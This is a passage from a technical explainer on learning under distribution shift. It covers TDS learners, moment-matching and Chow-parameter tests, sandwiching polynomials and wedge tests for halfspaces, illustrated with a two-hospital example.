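so an accepted hypothesis with error near 1/2 shows that the distance is small. The tester-learner's guarantee rules out the possibility that training simply missed a better rule, which was the weakness of the 2006 workaround by Ben-David's group. Bun and colleagues also find a use for queries: they make it possible to return a rule from the class itself, such as an actual halfspace, where polynomial regression would return something more complicated.

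*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto et al., 2026) applies the same idea to property testing, where an algorithm decides whether a function has some property or is far from having it. Its testers may abstain, but not when the inputs follow the assumed distribution. They can test whether a function is a conjunction (an "and" of several conditions) with about 1/ε queries, compared with about d^(1/3) for testers that make no assumption. Monotonicity is again hard to test this way. A tester that must fix its queries in advance can use about √d of them when the inputs are known to be uniform, but it needs at least 2^(Ω(d^(1/4))) if it must also avoid wrong answers on other distributions.

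All the learning results above assume that the training examples and the future patients come from the same distribution. Hospital A can measure the error of h directly, so it needs the tester-learner only to find out whether another rule would do much better. Hospital B has no labels, so it cannot even measure the error of h, and a guarantee issued at A covers only patients drawn from A's distribution.

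## What exactly does a TDS learner promise?

In November 2023 Klivans and colleagues gave a definition that covers hospital B's patients as well as A's. Their paper appeared in 2024 at COLT, a learning theory conference. A TDS learner receives A's labelled records and B's unlabelled records. It either rejects B's records, or accepts them and returns a classifier h.

The definition fixes a concept class and a training marginal D, such as the standard Gaussian. In the realizable setting, some rule f in the class labels every patient at both hospitals correctly. For every such f and every test marginal, the learner must meet two conditions:

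- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ, if it accepts, then P_test[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.
- *Completeness*: if the test marginal equals D, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probabilities are over the random draw of both samples. In the agnostic setting completeness is unchanged, and the soundness bound becomes

test error of h ≤ ψ(λ) + ε,

where λ is the joint error and ψ depends on the algorithm. The slow learner that computes the discrepancy has ψ(λ) = 2λ. A general method in the same paper has ψ(λ) = 32λ, so a joint error of only 2% already gives a useless bound of 64%.

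A learner can easily meet either condition without the other. For example, a learner that always rejects is sound. If it instead ignores B's records, trains on A's and always accepts, it is complete but not sound, because it would accept the patients in the right-hand wedge of the first picture, where its error could be 100%.

No finite sample can establish that the two marginals are exactly equal, so a learner cannot meet both conditions by accepting only when they are. It also has to accept lookalikes such as the forged Gaussian of the previous section, and h must then be accurate on them too. Much of the difficulty of TDS learning comes from this requirement.

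### What B has to take on trust

The definition assumes nothing about B's marginal distribution. B's patients may be older, sicker or chosen by an adversary, as long as B's sample is a random draw from the population B will use h on.

The promise depends on three assumptions. First, A's inputs must follow D, or neither condition applies. Klivans and colleagues note that, for homogeneous halfspaces, a tester-learner of the kind described in the previous section can check this assumption as well. Second, the concept class must be the right one. Third, λ must be zero or small. B cannot check this, so in the agnostic setting B gets a formula that contains an unknown number, λ.

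### What the two verdicts mean

Acceptance limits the average error over B's patients. With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 patients, h may mislabel 500, and all 500 may have the same rare condition. So B can't tell a particular patient that the prediction is 95% likely to be right.

δ limits how often the learner accepts a bad classifier, not the share of acceptances that are bad. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a learner with δ = 0.05, and 990 of them have a harmful shift. About 50 of those 990 may wrongly accept a classifier, while the other ten hospitals add only ten correct acceptances. About five in six acceptances would then be wrong. Where harmful shifts are common, a user needs δ to be much smaller than 0.05.

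A rejection is evidence that the training and test marginals differ, since a learner rejects equal marginals with probability at most δ, but it does not show that h predicts badly on the test set. Klivans (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning with Distribution Shift*, describes the test as detecting shift relative to a fixed output classifier, but the definition does not require the shift to increase that classifier's error. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), the first TDS algorithms were allowed to reject even a minuscule shift.

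An example in the plane shows that shift, harm and verdict need not match. Suppose A's inputs are Gaussian and the class is homogeneous halfspaces, so that every rule is a line through the origin. Suppose also that we know from A's labels that the true line is within 1° of the learned one. The learner can then be wrong only about patients whose direction from the origin is within 1° of the learned line. We call these patients doubtful. They occupy 1° on each side of the line at both of its ends, or 4° of the full circle, so they make up 1.1% of A's patients.

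With ε = 0.05, a simplified version of one of Klivans and colleagues' algorithms accepts if at most 3.75% of B's sample is doubtful, leaving 1.25% for sampling error. Suppose that, unknown to the learner, the true line is 0.5° anticlockwise of the learned one. In the last two rows of the table, the other 80% of B's patients are distributed like A's.

| Patients at B | Shift in inputs? | Error of h | Verdict |
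|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | no | 0.3% | accept |
| Same as A's, but every label is reversed | no | 99.7% | accept |
| Every patient twice as far from the origin | yes | 0.3% | accept |
| 20% lie within 1° clockwise of the learned line | yes | 0.2% | reject |
| 20% lie between the learned line and the true line | yes | 20.2% | reject |

Doubling the distances is a large shift, with a total variation distance of 0.47, but it moves nobody across either line, and this learner accepts it. A learner that compared the average squares of the measurements would reject it. The definition allows both responses.

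When a fifth of B's patients cluster near the learned line, the learner rejects the test set, no matter which side of the line they are on. B would need labels to know whether h is right about all of these patients, as it is on the clockwise side, or wrong about all of them, as it is on the other side.

### Why the joint error cannot be avoided

If B's labels are reversed, the learner accepts a classifier that is almost always wrong. This is consistent with its guarantee, because λ is then 1 and the bound allows any error. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ for any class that contains the reverse of each of its rules.

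Suppose a learner guaranteed a test error of at most λ/2 + ε, with ε = 0.1. Let f label A's patients, let B have the same marginal distribution as A, and consider two possibilities for B's labels.

- They follow f. Then λ = 0, and the learner promises an error of at most 10%.
- They are all the reverse of f. For any input, a rule is then right at one hospital and wrong at the other, so its two errors add up to 1. Hence λ = 1, and the learner promises an error of at most 60%.

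The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot adapt h to the right one. If h has an error of at most 10% in the first case, its error in the second is at least 90%. Every h therefore exceeds the promised error bound in at least one case. The marginals are equal, so the learner must accept with probability at least 1 − δ, but in each case the probability that it accepts and outputs an h that exceeds the bound must be at most δ. This requires 1 − δ ≤ 2δ, which is false for any δ below 1/3. The same argument rules out a bound of cλ + ε for every constant c below 1 when ε is less than (1 − c)/2.

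The paper calls this construction contrived, since A's data give no useful information about B's labels. But a milder version is realistic. Suppose doctors at B use a different criterion for a borderline group that makes up 10% of patients at both hospitals, and so label that whole group the opposite way. Any rule is wrong about each borderline patient at exactly one of the two hospitals, so λ is at least 10%, and f achieves exactly 10%. A learner with ε = 0.01 still has to accept, because the inputs have not changed. With high probability its classifier differs from f on at most 1% of patients, so it is wrong on at least 9% of patients at B.

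No test of this kind can therefore detect a change in the labelling rule, however many unlabelled records B collects. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a related result, that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be estimated if and only if A's labelled distribution, B's marginal and the assumptions about the shift together determine how B's labels depend on the inputs. Assuming covariate shift is enough if B's patients all lie where A has patients too, but B would have to justify that assumption from medical knowledge or from some labels of its own. A handful of labelled patients would be enough to expose a complete reversal of the labelling rule.

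### Getting down to λ + ε

The lower bound leaves open whether a learner can achieve λ + ε exactly. Stavropoulos describes the standard agnostic guarantee as λ + opt + ε, where opt is the smallest training error in the class, and shows how to remove opt. The new soundness condition is

the maximum, over all f in the class, of (P_test[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − training error of f) ≤ ε.

The condition uses no test labels. It is sufficient because, as in the proof of the discrepancy bound, the test error of h is at most that of f*, the rule that attains λ, plus P_test[h ≠ f*]. The condition limits the second term to the training error of f* plus ε, so the test error of h is at most λ + ε. Stavropoulos also proves that the maximum equals the largest amount by which the test error of h can exceed λ, over all possible labellings of B's patients. The condition is therefore no stricter than necessary for a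 guarantee that holds under every labelling.

Meeting it may require a classifier that makes random choices. Suppose the treatment works for 70% of A's patients, regardless of their measurements, and the class contains only "always +" and "always -". The best rule on A's data is "always +", but its maximum is 0.3, because it disagrees with "always -" on every patient, a rate of 1, while "always -" has a training error of 0.7. A classifier that answers + with probability 0.7 reduces the maximum to 0.

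If the treatment fails for everyone at B, then λ = 0.7, "always +" is wrong on 100% of B's patients, and the random classifier is wrong on 70%. But if B's patients respond as A's do, "always +" is wrong on 30% and the random classifier on 42%. The classifier with the sharper guarantee can therefore be less accurate when nothing has changed.

### Making failure unlikely

Suppose a TDS learner fails with probability 10%, and B wants to reduce that to 0.1%. B can run it several times but has no held-out labels to choose the best run. If B picks one of the accepted classifiers at random, the failure probability is still near 10%.

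Klivans and colleagues run the learner a number of times proportional to log(1/(εδ)), each time on fresh samples, where δ is now the failure probability B wants. If most runs reject, the combined learner rejects. Otherwise it labels each patient by a majority vote of the classifiers from the accepting runs.

A majority vote of good classifiers can be less accurate than any one of them. For example, if three classifiers are each wrong on 10% of patients, and each pair is wrong together on a separate 5%, the majority is wrong on 15%. The proof has to show that such overlaps add only a limited amount of error.

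Let η = ψ(λ) + ε be the error bound for a single run. A classifier is good if it meets that bound, and a patient is hard if a random good classifier mislabels them with probability above 1/3. Each good classifier mislabels at most a fraction η of patients, so at most a fraction 3η of patients can be hard. For any other patient, a random good classifier is right with probability at least 2/3. Bad acceptances are rare enough that each vote on such a patient is still right more than half the time, so with enough votes the majority is almost certainly right. The proof allows another η for the other patients whom the majority still mislabels, which brings the total error bound to 4η = 4ψ(λ) + 4ε.

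In the realizable setting, B can cancel the factor of four by running the original learner with ε/4. This increases the running time by only a constant factor if the running time is polynomial in 1/ε, but if it is d^(1/ε²), the exponent becomes 16 times as large. In the agnostic setting, the fourfold increase in ψ(λ) remains because B cannot reduce λ.

### How TDS learning differs from its neighbours

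The table gives the usual form of each guarantee. PQ learning, which declines single patients, has a later section to itself.

| Model | Unlabelled test data? | May it reject? | Test distribution | Bound on the test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learning, realizable | no | no | same as training | ε |
| Domain adaptation | yes | no | any | training error + λ + discrepancy |
| Testable learning | no | yes | same as training | opt + ε |
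| TDS learning | yes | yes | any | ψ(λ) + ε |

When there is no shift, a realizable TDS learner must accept and return a classifier with error at most ε, so it is also a PAC learner. Unlike the bounds in domain adaptation, its error bound has no discrepancy term, because the learner can reject the test set instead of returning a classifier with a weak guarantee.

TDS learning differs most clearly from testable learning when no training marginal is fixed in advance. A tester-learner then has no distributional assumption to check, and Klivans and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that testable learning becomes ordinary agnostic learning. A TDS learner still has training and test samples to compare.

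TDS learning can also be the easier task. Suppose each record has d yes-or-no answers. A *parity* rule labels a record + if the number of yes answers to a hidden subset of the questions is odd. With arbitrary label noise, researchers believe that learning parities takes time 2^(Ω(d/polylog d)), even when the inputs are uniform. Klivans and colleagues point out that in the realizable setting, TDS learning of parities takes only polynomial time for any training distribution.

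One way to do this uses arithmetic modulo 2, with yes as 1 and no as 0. If a patient's record is the sum of some of A's records, the labels of those records determine the patient's label. The learner accepts if nearly all of B's records are such sums, which it can check by solving linear equations. If B's patients are distributed like A's, the average probability that a new record is not a sum of some of A's m records is at most d/(m + 1), or about 1% for d = 100 and m = 10,000. The method fails with noisy labels because a single wrong label among A's records can make every label computed from it wrong.

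## How can matching averages certify a low test error?

Klivans and colleagues defined TDS learning and gave a general method for it. Their learner computes averages over B's records, such as the average of x₁x₂ or of x₃⁴, and accepts only if each is close to its value under the training marginal. An error rate is a probability, so it isn't obvious how these averages could limit it.

Suppose each patient has a single measurement x, A's measurements are standard Gaussian, and the true rule is + when x is at least 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 of A's patients get a +. A learner with a few thousand labelled records will probably see none and return "always -", whose error at B is the share of B's patients with x ≥ 4. But (x/4)⁸ is never negative and is at least 1 for each of those patients, so

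P_test[x ≥ 4] ≤ (average of x⁸ over B's patients) / 4⁸.

The Gaussian average of x⁸ is 105. If B's average matches it, the error is at most 105/65,536, or 0.16%, whatever else B's distribution looks like. Matching only the average of x² would limit the error to 1/16, or 6.25%.

If each patient had only one measurement, B could count the patients with extreme values. With 100 measurements, the true rule may single out patients who are extreme in any direction w, and B cannot tell which direction from A's labels. But for every w, (w · x)⁸ is a weighted sum of products of eight coordinates, so B can check every direction with the same list of averages.

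### The algorithm

A *monomial* is a product of coordinates, such as x₁x₂ or x₃⁴. Its *degree* is the number of factors, and its average is a *moment*. The algorithm codes the labels as +1 and −1 and uses a degree k that depends on the concept class and on ε.

1. Compute all moments of B's records up to degree 2k.
2. Reject if any of them differs from its value under the training marginal by more than a tolerance Δ.
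3. Otherwise, among the polynomials of degree at most k whose coefficients do not exceed a bound M in absolute value, find the p with the smallest average squared error on A's labels.
4. Accept, and return the classifier h(x) = sign(p(x)).

Completeness is easy to prove. If the marginals are equal and B has enough records, all the moments are close to their expected values and the algorithm accepts. Soundness is harder, because the algorithm fits p at A and has no labels at B to check it against.

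### Carrying the fit from A to B

Soundness requires a stronger version of the sandwiching polynomials used in testable learning. In both settings, each rule f in the class must have two polynomials of degree at most k, p_down and p_up, with p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up at every point. Testable learning needs only a small average gap between them (L1 sandwiching). Here, the average squared gap, (p_up − p_down)², must be at most ε′ under the training marginal, where ε′ is about a hundredth of ε (*L2 sandwiching*). In the example above, p_down = −1 and p_up = −1 + 2(x/4)⁸ sandwich the true rule, with an average squared gap of 0.0019.

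The main tool is a *transfer lemma*. Let p₁ and p₂ be polynomials of degree at most k with coefficients of at most M. If B's records pass the moment check, then

|average of (p₁ − p₂)² over B's records − its average under the training marginal| ≤ M² d^(4k) Δ.

The proof expands the square into a polynomial of degree at most 2k, which is why the algorithm checks moments up to that degree. The polynomial has at most about d^(2k) terms, each with a coefficient of at most about M² d^(2k), and each moment is off by at most Δ. Multiplying these three quantities gives the bound, and the algorithm sets Δ so that the product equals ε′.

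The true rule is not a polynomial, so the lemma does not apply to it directly. We can still use the lemma through the sandwich, which holds at every point and therefore at each of B's patients. Let f* be the rule that attains the joint error λ, with training error λ_train and test error λ_test. We define dist(a, b) as the square root of the average of (a − b)², taken either over B's records or under the training marginal.

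```
share of B's records on which h and f* disagree
  ≤ dist_test(p, f*)²

dist_test(p, f*)
  ≤ dist_test(p, p_down) + dist_test(p_down, f*)
  ≤ dist_test(p, p_down) + dist_test(p_down, p_up)
  ≤ dist_train(p, p_down) + dist_train(p_down, p_up) + 2√ε′
  ≤ 4√λ_train + a constant times √ε′
```

The first inequality holds because wherever h and f* disagree, p is on the wrong side of zero, so it differs from f* by at least 1. The second is the triangle inequality. The third step uses the sandwich, in which f* lies between p_down and p_up, and the fourth applies the transfer lemma to two pairs of polynomials.

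The last line uses A's labels, which differ from f* by 2 on a fraction λ_train of patients, so their distance from f* is 2√λ_train. Since p_down is close to f*, it is about the same distance from the labels, and p fits the labels at least as well, up to small errors. The distance from p to f* is therefore at most about 4√λ_train, by the triangle inequality.

Squaring the sum at most doubles the sum of the squares, and 2 × 4² = 32. Adding the test error of f* gives

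test error of h ≤ λ_test + 32λ_train + ε ≤ 32λ + ε.

The algorithm runs in time d^(O(k)). If the best rule is wrong on 1% of patients at each hospital, the first bound is 33% + ε. This is about half of what 32λ gives, but still far too weak for a hospital. The factor of 32 applies only to errors in A's labels, so if some rule fits A perfectly and is wrong on 1% of B's patients, the bound is 1% + ε.

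### Why absolute differences do not transfer

The proof uses squared distance because moments determine the average of a polynomial's square but not of its absolute value. For example, let p₁(x) = x and p₂(x) = 0, and compare a standard Gaussian with a fair coin that gives +1 or −1. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of (p₁ − p₂)² is 1 for both. But the average of |p₁ − p₂| is about 0.80 for the Gaussian and 1 for the coin.

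Checking a few more moments doesn't remove the difference. Let x be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. This distribution has the same moments as the Gaussian up to degree 5, but its average of |x| is 0.58.

Testable learning avoids this problem because the learner fits its polynomial to labels from the same distribution on which its error is measured. In TDS learning, the learner fits the polynomial on A and must show that p and p_down are still close on B.

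This requires a stronger condition on the concept class. A small average squared gap implies a small average gap, but the converse fails because a polynomial can be very large on rare inputs. If the gap is 100 for one patient in 10,000 and zero for the rest, the average gap is 0.01 but the average squared gap is 1.

### Which classes have such polynomials?

Researchers had already constructed L1-sandwiching polynomials in the theory of pseudorandomness, which studies how well a few random bits can stand in for many. Klivans and colleagues extended some of these constructions to L2. In the table, "yes-or-no" means the training marginal is uniform over all combinations of d answers.

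| Concept class | Training marginal | Degree k | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halfspaces | Gaussian or yes-or-no | Õ(1/ε²) | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | Gaussian or yes-or-no | Õ(m⁶/ε²) | d^(Õ(m⁶/ε²)) |
| Decision trees of size s | yes-or-no | O(log(s/ε)) | d^(O(log(s/ε))) |
| Formulas of size s and depth t | yes-or-no | √s · O(log(s/ε))^(5t/2) | d^(√s · O(log(s/ε))^(5t/2)) |

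Decision trees have the simplest construction. In a decision tree, each input follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a label. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the factor (1 + x₁)/2 is 1 if the first answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A product of k such factors therefore indicates whether an input follows a given path of k questions. The tree is the sum of these products, each multiplied by its path's label, so a tree with at most k questions on any path is a polynomial of degree at most k.

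We can sandwich a deeper tree between two shallower ones by stopping it after k questions. Some records will not have reached a leaf by then. Giving all of them a + produces a tree that is never below the original, and giving all of them a - produces one that is never above it. The two trees differ only on these unfinished records, which make up at most a fraction s/2^k of the uniform distribution, where s is the size of the original tree. For s = 1,000 and k = 20, that is less than 0.1%.

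If an adversary filled B's test set with patients who reach a deep branch, the moment check would detect the excess, because the share of records that reach a given branch after k questions is the average of a degree-k polynomial.

A formula combines answers with "and", "or" and "not". For formulas, Klivans and colleagues start from a known polynomial that is within √ε/2 of the formula on every record. They add √ε/2 to get p_up and subtract it to get p_down, so the squared gap between them is ε everywhere.

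### What the check costs

With d = 100 measurements, the number of monomials grows quickly with the degree.

| Degree k of the fit | Coefficients to fit | Moments to check (up to degree 2k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 5,151 | 4.6 million |
| 4 | 4.6 million | 350 billion |

Suppose B has a million records, each monomial takes one step per record, and the machine performs a billion steps per second. Checking moments up to degree 4 then takes about 77 minutes, and up to degree 8 about 11 years. For halfspaces at ε = 0.1, the formula 1/ε² gives a degree of around 100, before constant factors.

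The tolerance is a worse obstacle. For d = 100, k = 2, ε = 0.1 and M = 1, the proof requires every moment to be within about 10⁻¹⁹ of its expected value. Averages over n records typically fluctuate by about 1/√n, so B would need about 10³⁸ patients. A sharper analysis could surely relax this, because the proof assumes that all the discrepancies add up in the worst possible way. High moments are also sensitive to outliers. For example, one patient with x = 100 among a million raises the average of x⁸ by 10 billion.

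### Testing the classifier's own correlations

Klivans and colleagues left open whether the weaker L1 sandwiching is enough for TDS learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that it is by changing the test. Their learner first trains a classifier h on A's records. Then, for every monomial up to degree k, it compares two averages between B's records and the training marginal:

- the average of the monomial, as before;
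- the average of h(x) times the monomial.

The averages that involve h are the *Chow parameters* of h. They measure how strongly the classifier's predictions correlate with each monomial.

In the example of the Gaussian and the coin, suppose that h(x) = sign(x). Its Chow parameter for the monomial x is the average of sign(x) · x = |x|. The moments did not determine this average, but the test measures it directly. It is 0.80 for the Gaussian and 1 for the coin.

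The proof rests on an identity for labels of ±1. The product h(x)f(x) is 1 where the two rules agree and −1 where they disagree, so

P[h(x) ≠ f(x)] = (1 − average of h·f) / 2.

For any rule f in the class, we can bound its disagreement with h at B by showing that the average of h·f is not much lower there than at A.

```
average of h·f at B
  = average of h·p_up at B − average of h·(p_up − f) at B
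  ≥ average of h·p_up at B − average of (p_up − p_down) at B
  ≈ average of h·p_up at A − average of (p_up − p_down) at A
  ≥ average of h·f at A − 2 × average of (p_up − p_down) at A
```

The second line holds because h is ±1 and p_up − f lies between 0 and p_up − p_down. The third uses the two checks: the Chow parameters determine the average of h·p_up, and the moments determine the average gap. The last line applies the sandwich again, this time at A. If the average gap at A is at most ε, then

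P_test[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ P_train[h(x) ≠ f(x)] + ε, up to the tolerance of the checks.

This argument doesn't require comparing p_down with a fitted polynomial, so squares are unnecessary and the check stops at degree k instead of 2k. For k = 4 and 100 measurements, the check uses about 9 million averages, compared with 350 billion for the original test.

The inequality holds for every f in the class at once, so the test bounds the localized discrepancy even when h is compared with the whole class, not just nearby rules. Computing ordinary discrepancy is NP-hard, but the test avoids this difficulty because the class has low-degree sandwiching polynomials under the known training marginal.

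### A smaller error and a free choice of classifier

Applying the inequality to f*, as in the proof of the discrepancy bound, gives a much better limit:

test error of h ≤ λ + training error of h + ε.

If the learner uses polynomial regression, the training error is within ε of opt, and the bound becomes λ + opt + O(ε). When the best rule is wrong on 1% of patients at each hospital, the bound is about 3%, compared with 33% for the original algorithm.

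The original algorithm always returns the sign of a polynomial. With the Chow test, h can be any classifier with a low training error, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that one party can train h and another can test it. Hospital A could train h with any software, then send h and its Chow parameters to B. B would need enough computing power for the comparison but no labelled records. The concept class still matters because λ refers to the best rule in the class and the test works only if the class has sandwiching polynomials.

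L1 sandwiching also works for classes for which no good L2 polynomials are known. A *constant-depth circuit* passes yes-or-no answers through a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates. For circuits of size s and depth t under the uniform distribution, the L1 method runs in time d^((log s)^(O(t)) · log(1/ε)). The L2 method covered only formulas, with an exponent that grows at least as fast as √s.

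A *degree-2 polynomial threshold function* labels patients by the sign of a quadratic polynomial, for example + inside an ellipse and - outside. Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave the first TDS learner for this class, under Gaussian or uniform yes-or-no inputs. It runs in time d^(Õ(1/ε⁹)). At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁹ is a billion, so the algorithm is too slow to run.

### Where L1 and L2 still differ

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known L1 and L2 bounds for constant-depth circuits are still exponentially far apart. For degree-2 polynomial thresholds on yes-or-no inputs, the best known L2 degree grows with d, while the L1 degree depends only on the error. The paper also shows that L1 sandwiching is enough for PQ learning, which previously required L2 sandwiching.

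One of its examples is the class of DNF formulas, which are an "or" of several "ands", such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and headache)". For constant error, the exponent of d falls from about √s to about log² s. With s = 1,000,000 and natural logarithms, it drops from 1,000 to about 190. With s = 1,000, the older exponent is smaller, at about 32 compared with 48. These figures ignore constants and further logarithmic factors, so they show only that the improvement applies to large formulas.

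For geometric classes, the difference between L1 and L2 is now much smaller. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a construction that works for the average of any fixed power of the gap. The table shows the degrees for Gaussian inputs at ε = 0.1, with logarithmic factors omitted from the new bounds.

| Concept class | Earlier degree | Degree since 2026 |
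|---|---|---|
| Intersections of m halfspaces | m⁶ | m³ |
| Any function of m halfspaces | 2^(O(m)) | m⁵ |
| Convex sets that depend on m dimensions | none known | m⁵ |
| Degree-q polynomial thresholds that depend on m dimensions | at least doubly exponential in q | q⁶m⁵ |

The earlier bound for functions of halfspaces came from building a one-dimensional polynomial for each halfspace and combining these polynomials along a decision tree, which can have exponentially many leaves. The new construction works with the whole boundary between + and - at once. It requires a number σ such that, for every distance ρ, at most a fraction σρ of A's patients lie within ρ of the boundary. It then has three steps.

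1. Replace the jump at the boundary by two ramps, one just outside the + region and one just inside. The outer ramp lies above f and the inner one below, and they differ only near the boundary.
2. Approximate each ramp by a polynomial within a large ball around the origin. Steeper ramps need higher degrees.
3. To the upper polynomial, add a term that is tiny near the origin and enormous outside the ball, so that the sum stays above f everywhere. Subtract such a term from the lower one. Gaussian patients are so rarely far from the origin that the average gap remains small.

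For L1 sandwiching under the Gaussian, the resulting degree is roughly σ²m³/ε⁴. For a single halfspace, σ is a constant. For an arbitrary function of m halfspaces, σ is at most of order m, which gives a degree of order m⁵/ε⁴. For an intersection of m halfspaces, σ is of order √(log m), which gives m³/ε⁴ up to a logarithmic factor. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) uses degrees of this form, m³/ε⁴ and m⁵/ε⁴, to obtain new guarantees for testable learning.

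The new bounds are better only in some cases, because the degree now grows as 1/ε⁴, while the earlier bound for intersections grows as 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, m³/ε⁴ is smaller than m⁶/ε² only when m³ exceeds 1/ε², which requires at least five halfspaces at ε = 0.1 and at least 22 at ε = 0.01.

Better polynomials would barely speed up moment matching for a single halfspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that sandwiching a halfspace to within ε requires a degree of order 1/ε². Even an ordinary approximating polynomial needs nearly that degree under the Gaussian, so moment matching with these polynomials takes at least about d^(1/ε²) time. In the realizable setting, Klivans and colleagues reduce this to d^(O(log 1/ε)) by first using A's labels to find roughly where the halfspace lies.

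## How is a single halfspace certified?

If the learned classifier h is wrong on only 1% of A's patients, the true rule must be close to h. A test of B's records then has to check only where h disagrees with rules close to it. This restriction, called *localization*, can make certifying a halfspace much faster than matching moments up to degree 1/ε².

### Discrepancy near the learned rule

Klivans and colleagues used this idea for halfspaces in 2023, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues turned it into a general definition a year later. For each classifier h, choose a neighbourhood N(h), which is a set of rules in the concept class. The *localized discrepancy* is

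the maximum, over all f in N(h), of (P_test[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − P_train[h(x) ≠ f(x)]).

Unlike the ordinary discrepancy distance, it covers only disagreements with h, and only an increase in disagreement counts.

Suppose that training guarantees two things: h has training error at most ε/2, and the true rule f* lies in N(h). In the realizable setting,

```
test error of h
  = P_test[h ≠ f*]
  ≤ P_train[h ≠ f*] + localized discrepancy
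  ≤ ε/2 + localized discrepancy
```

A learner that accepts only when the localized discrepancy is at most ε/2 is therefore sound. If the marginals are equal, the localized discrepancy is zero, so the learner accepts. Any ordinary learner with these guarantees becomes a TDS learner when combined with an efficient test for the localized discrepancy.

The definition tightens the 50.1% bound from the earlier cut-off example. If N(h) contains only the cut-offs that disagree with h on at most 0.1% of A's patients, the localized discrepancy is at most 0.1%, and the bound on the test error falls to 0.2%.

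A smaller neighbourhood N(h) makes testing easier, but training must then locate the true rule more precisely. The Chow parameter test of the previous section uses the whole class as N(h), so training needs no extra guarantee. If N(h) contained only h, there would be nothing to test, but training would have to recover the true rule exactly.

### Wedges between two halfspaces

For homogeneous halfspaces, angles measure closeness. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the learned hyperplane and w* the one perpendicular to the true hyperplane, with an angle θ between them. Whether the two rules agree about a patient depends only on the patient's position in the plane that contains w and w*. In that plane the rules disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. Gaussian data have no preferred direction, so the wedges contain a fraction

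2θ / 2π = θ/π

of A's patients. An angle of 1.8° gives 1%. But B's patients may all lie in those wedges, in which case h is wrong about every one of them.

B could count the patients near the learned line if each patient had only two measurements. With 100 measurements, the true hyperplane may be tilted away from the learned one in any combination of 99 perpendicular directions, and each tilt has its own pair of wedges. At 1.8°, each pair contains 1% of Gaussian patients, but all the wedges together contain about 25%. B can't inspect infinitely many wedges one at a time, and a bound based on their combined share would be far too pessimistic.

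### One test for every wedge

Let u be the direction in which the true hyperplane tilts, perpendicular to w. A patient in a wedge at distance s from the learned hyperplane must be at least s/tan θ from the origin along u. When θ is 1.8°, this is about 32s. So every patient in a wedge is either very close to the learned hyperplane or very far from the origin along u.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, describe a simple test that checks both possibilities:

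1. Count B's patients in a narrow strip around the learned hyperplane, and reject if there are too many.
2. Find the direction u in which the average of (u · x)² over B's records is largest, and reject if this average is too large.

The second step covers all directions at once, because the largest average over directions is the top eigenvalue of a single d × d matrix. Standard software computes this eigenvalue quickly. If it is at most 1, Chebyshev's inequality implies that, in any given direction, at most a fraction 1/r² of B's patients lie further out than r.

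Suppose θ is 1.8°, the strip extends 0.135 on each side, and B's values for both checks equal the Gaussian ones. The strip then contains 10.8% of B's patients. Patients in a wedge but outside the strip must be at least 4.3 from the origin along u, and at most 5.4% of B's patients are that far out. A wedge can therefore contain at most about 16% of B's patients. The published thresholds are looser, to allow for sampling error, and give a limit of 7θ^(2/3) with θ in radians.

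The exponent 2/3 is a weakness because the limit shrinks more slowly than the angle θ. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues, 2023) gives a test whose limit is proportional to θ. This test needs the largest eigenvalue of only one random matrix, while earlier tests either had a worse bound or needed many random matrices.

A weighted average shows how one matrix can be enough. Every patient in a wedge satisfies

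tan²θ · (u · x)² / (w · x)² ≥ 1.

The share of B's patients in the wedge but outside the strip is therefore at most the average of the left-hand side over B's records, counting patients inside the strip as zero. The weights 1/(w · x)² do not depend on u, so the largest such average is again the top eigenvalue of one matrix. For Gaussian data and a strip of half-width θ, the strip and the weighted average each add about 0.8θ to the limit.

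| Angle | Share of Gaussian patients in the wedges | Limit from strip and spread | Limit from weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8° | 1% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.18° | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

These limits include no allowance for sampling error, which a real test needs. They hold for any test set that passes, whatever its distribution.

### Noisy labels

Wedge tests also work in the agnostic setting, where Klivans and colleagues use one to obtain a test error of O(λ) + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The training marginal can be any isotropic log-concave distribution. *Log-concave* means that the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a convex body. *Isotropic* means that the mean is zero and the variance is one in every direction. For all these distributions, the disagreement between two homogeneous halfspaces is within a constant factor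 of the angle between them.

The learner first runs a known algorithm that finds a halfspace h whose training error is at most a constant times the best possible, plus ε. Let f* now be the rule that attains the joint error λ. As in the proof of the discrepancy bound, h and f* disagree on at most O(λ) + ε of A's patients, so the angle between them is also O(λ) + ε. If B's records pass the wedge test, h and f* disagree on at most O(λ) + ε of B's patients. Adding the test error of f* gives the bound on the test error of h.

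Suppose A's data are Gaussian, f* is wrong on 1% of patients at each hospital, and h is wrong on 2% at A. The two rules disagree on at most 3% of A's patients, so the angle between them is at most 5.4°. A weighted test tuned to that angle limits their disagreement at B to about 14%, so h's error there is at most about 15%. The Chow test would lower that bound to 4% + ε, but it takes time d^(Õ(1/ε²)).

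The proof also requires on the order of d⁴/ε² unlabelled test records. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 billion, ignoring constant factors.

### The disagreement region

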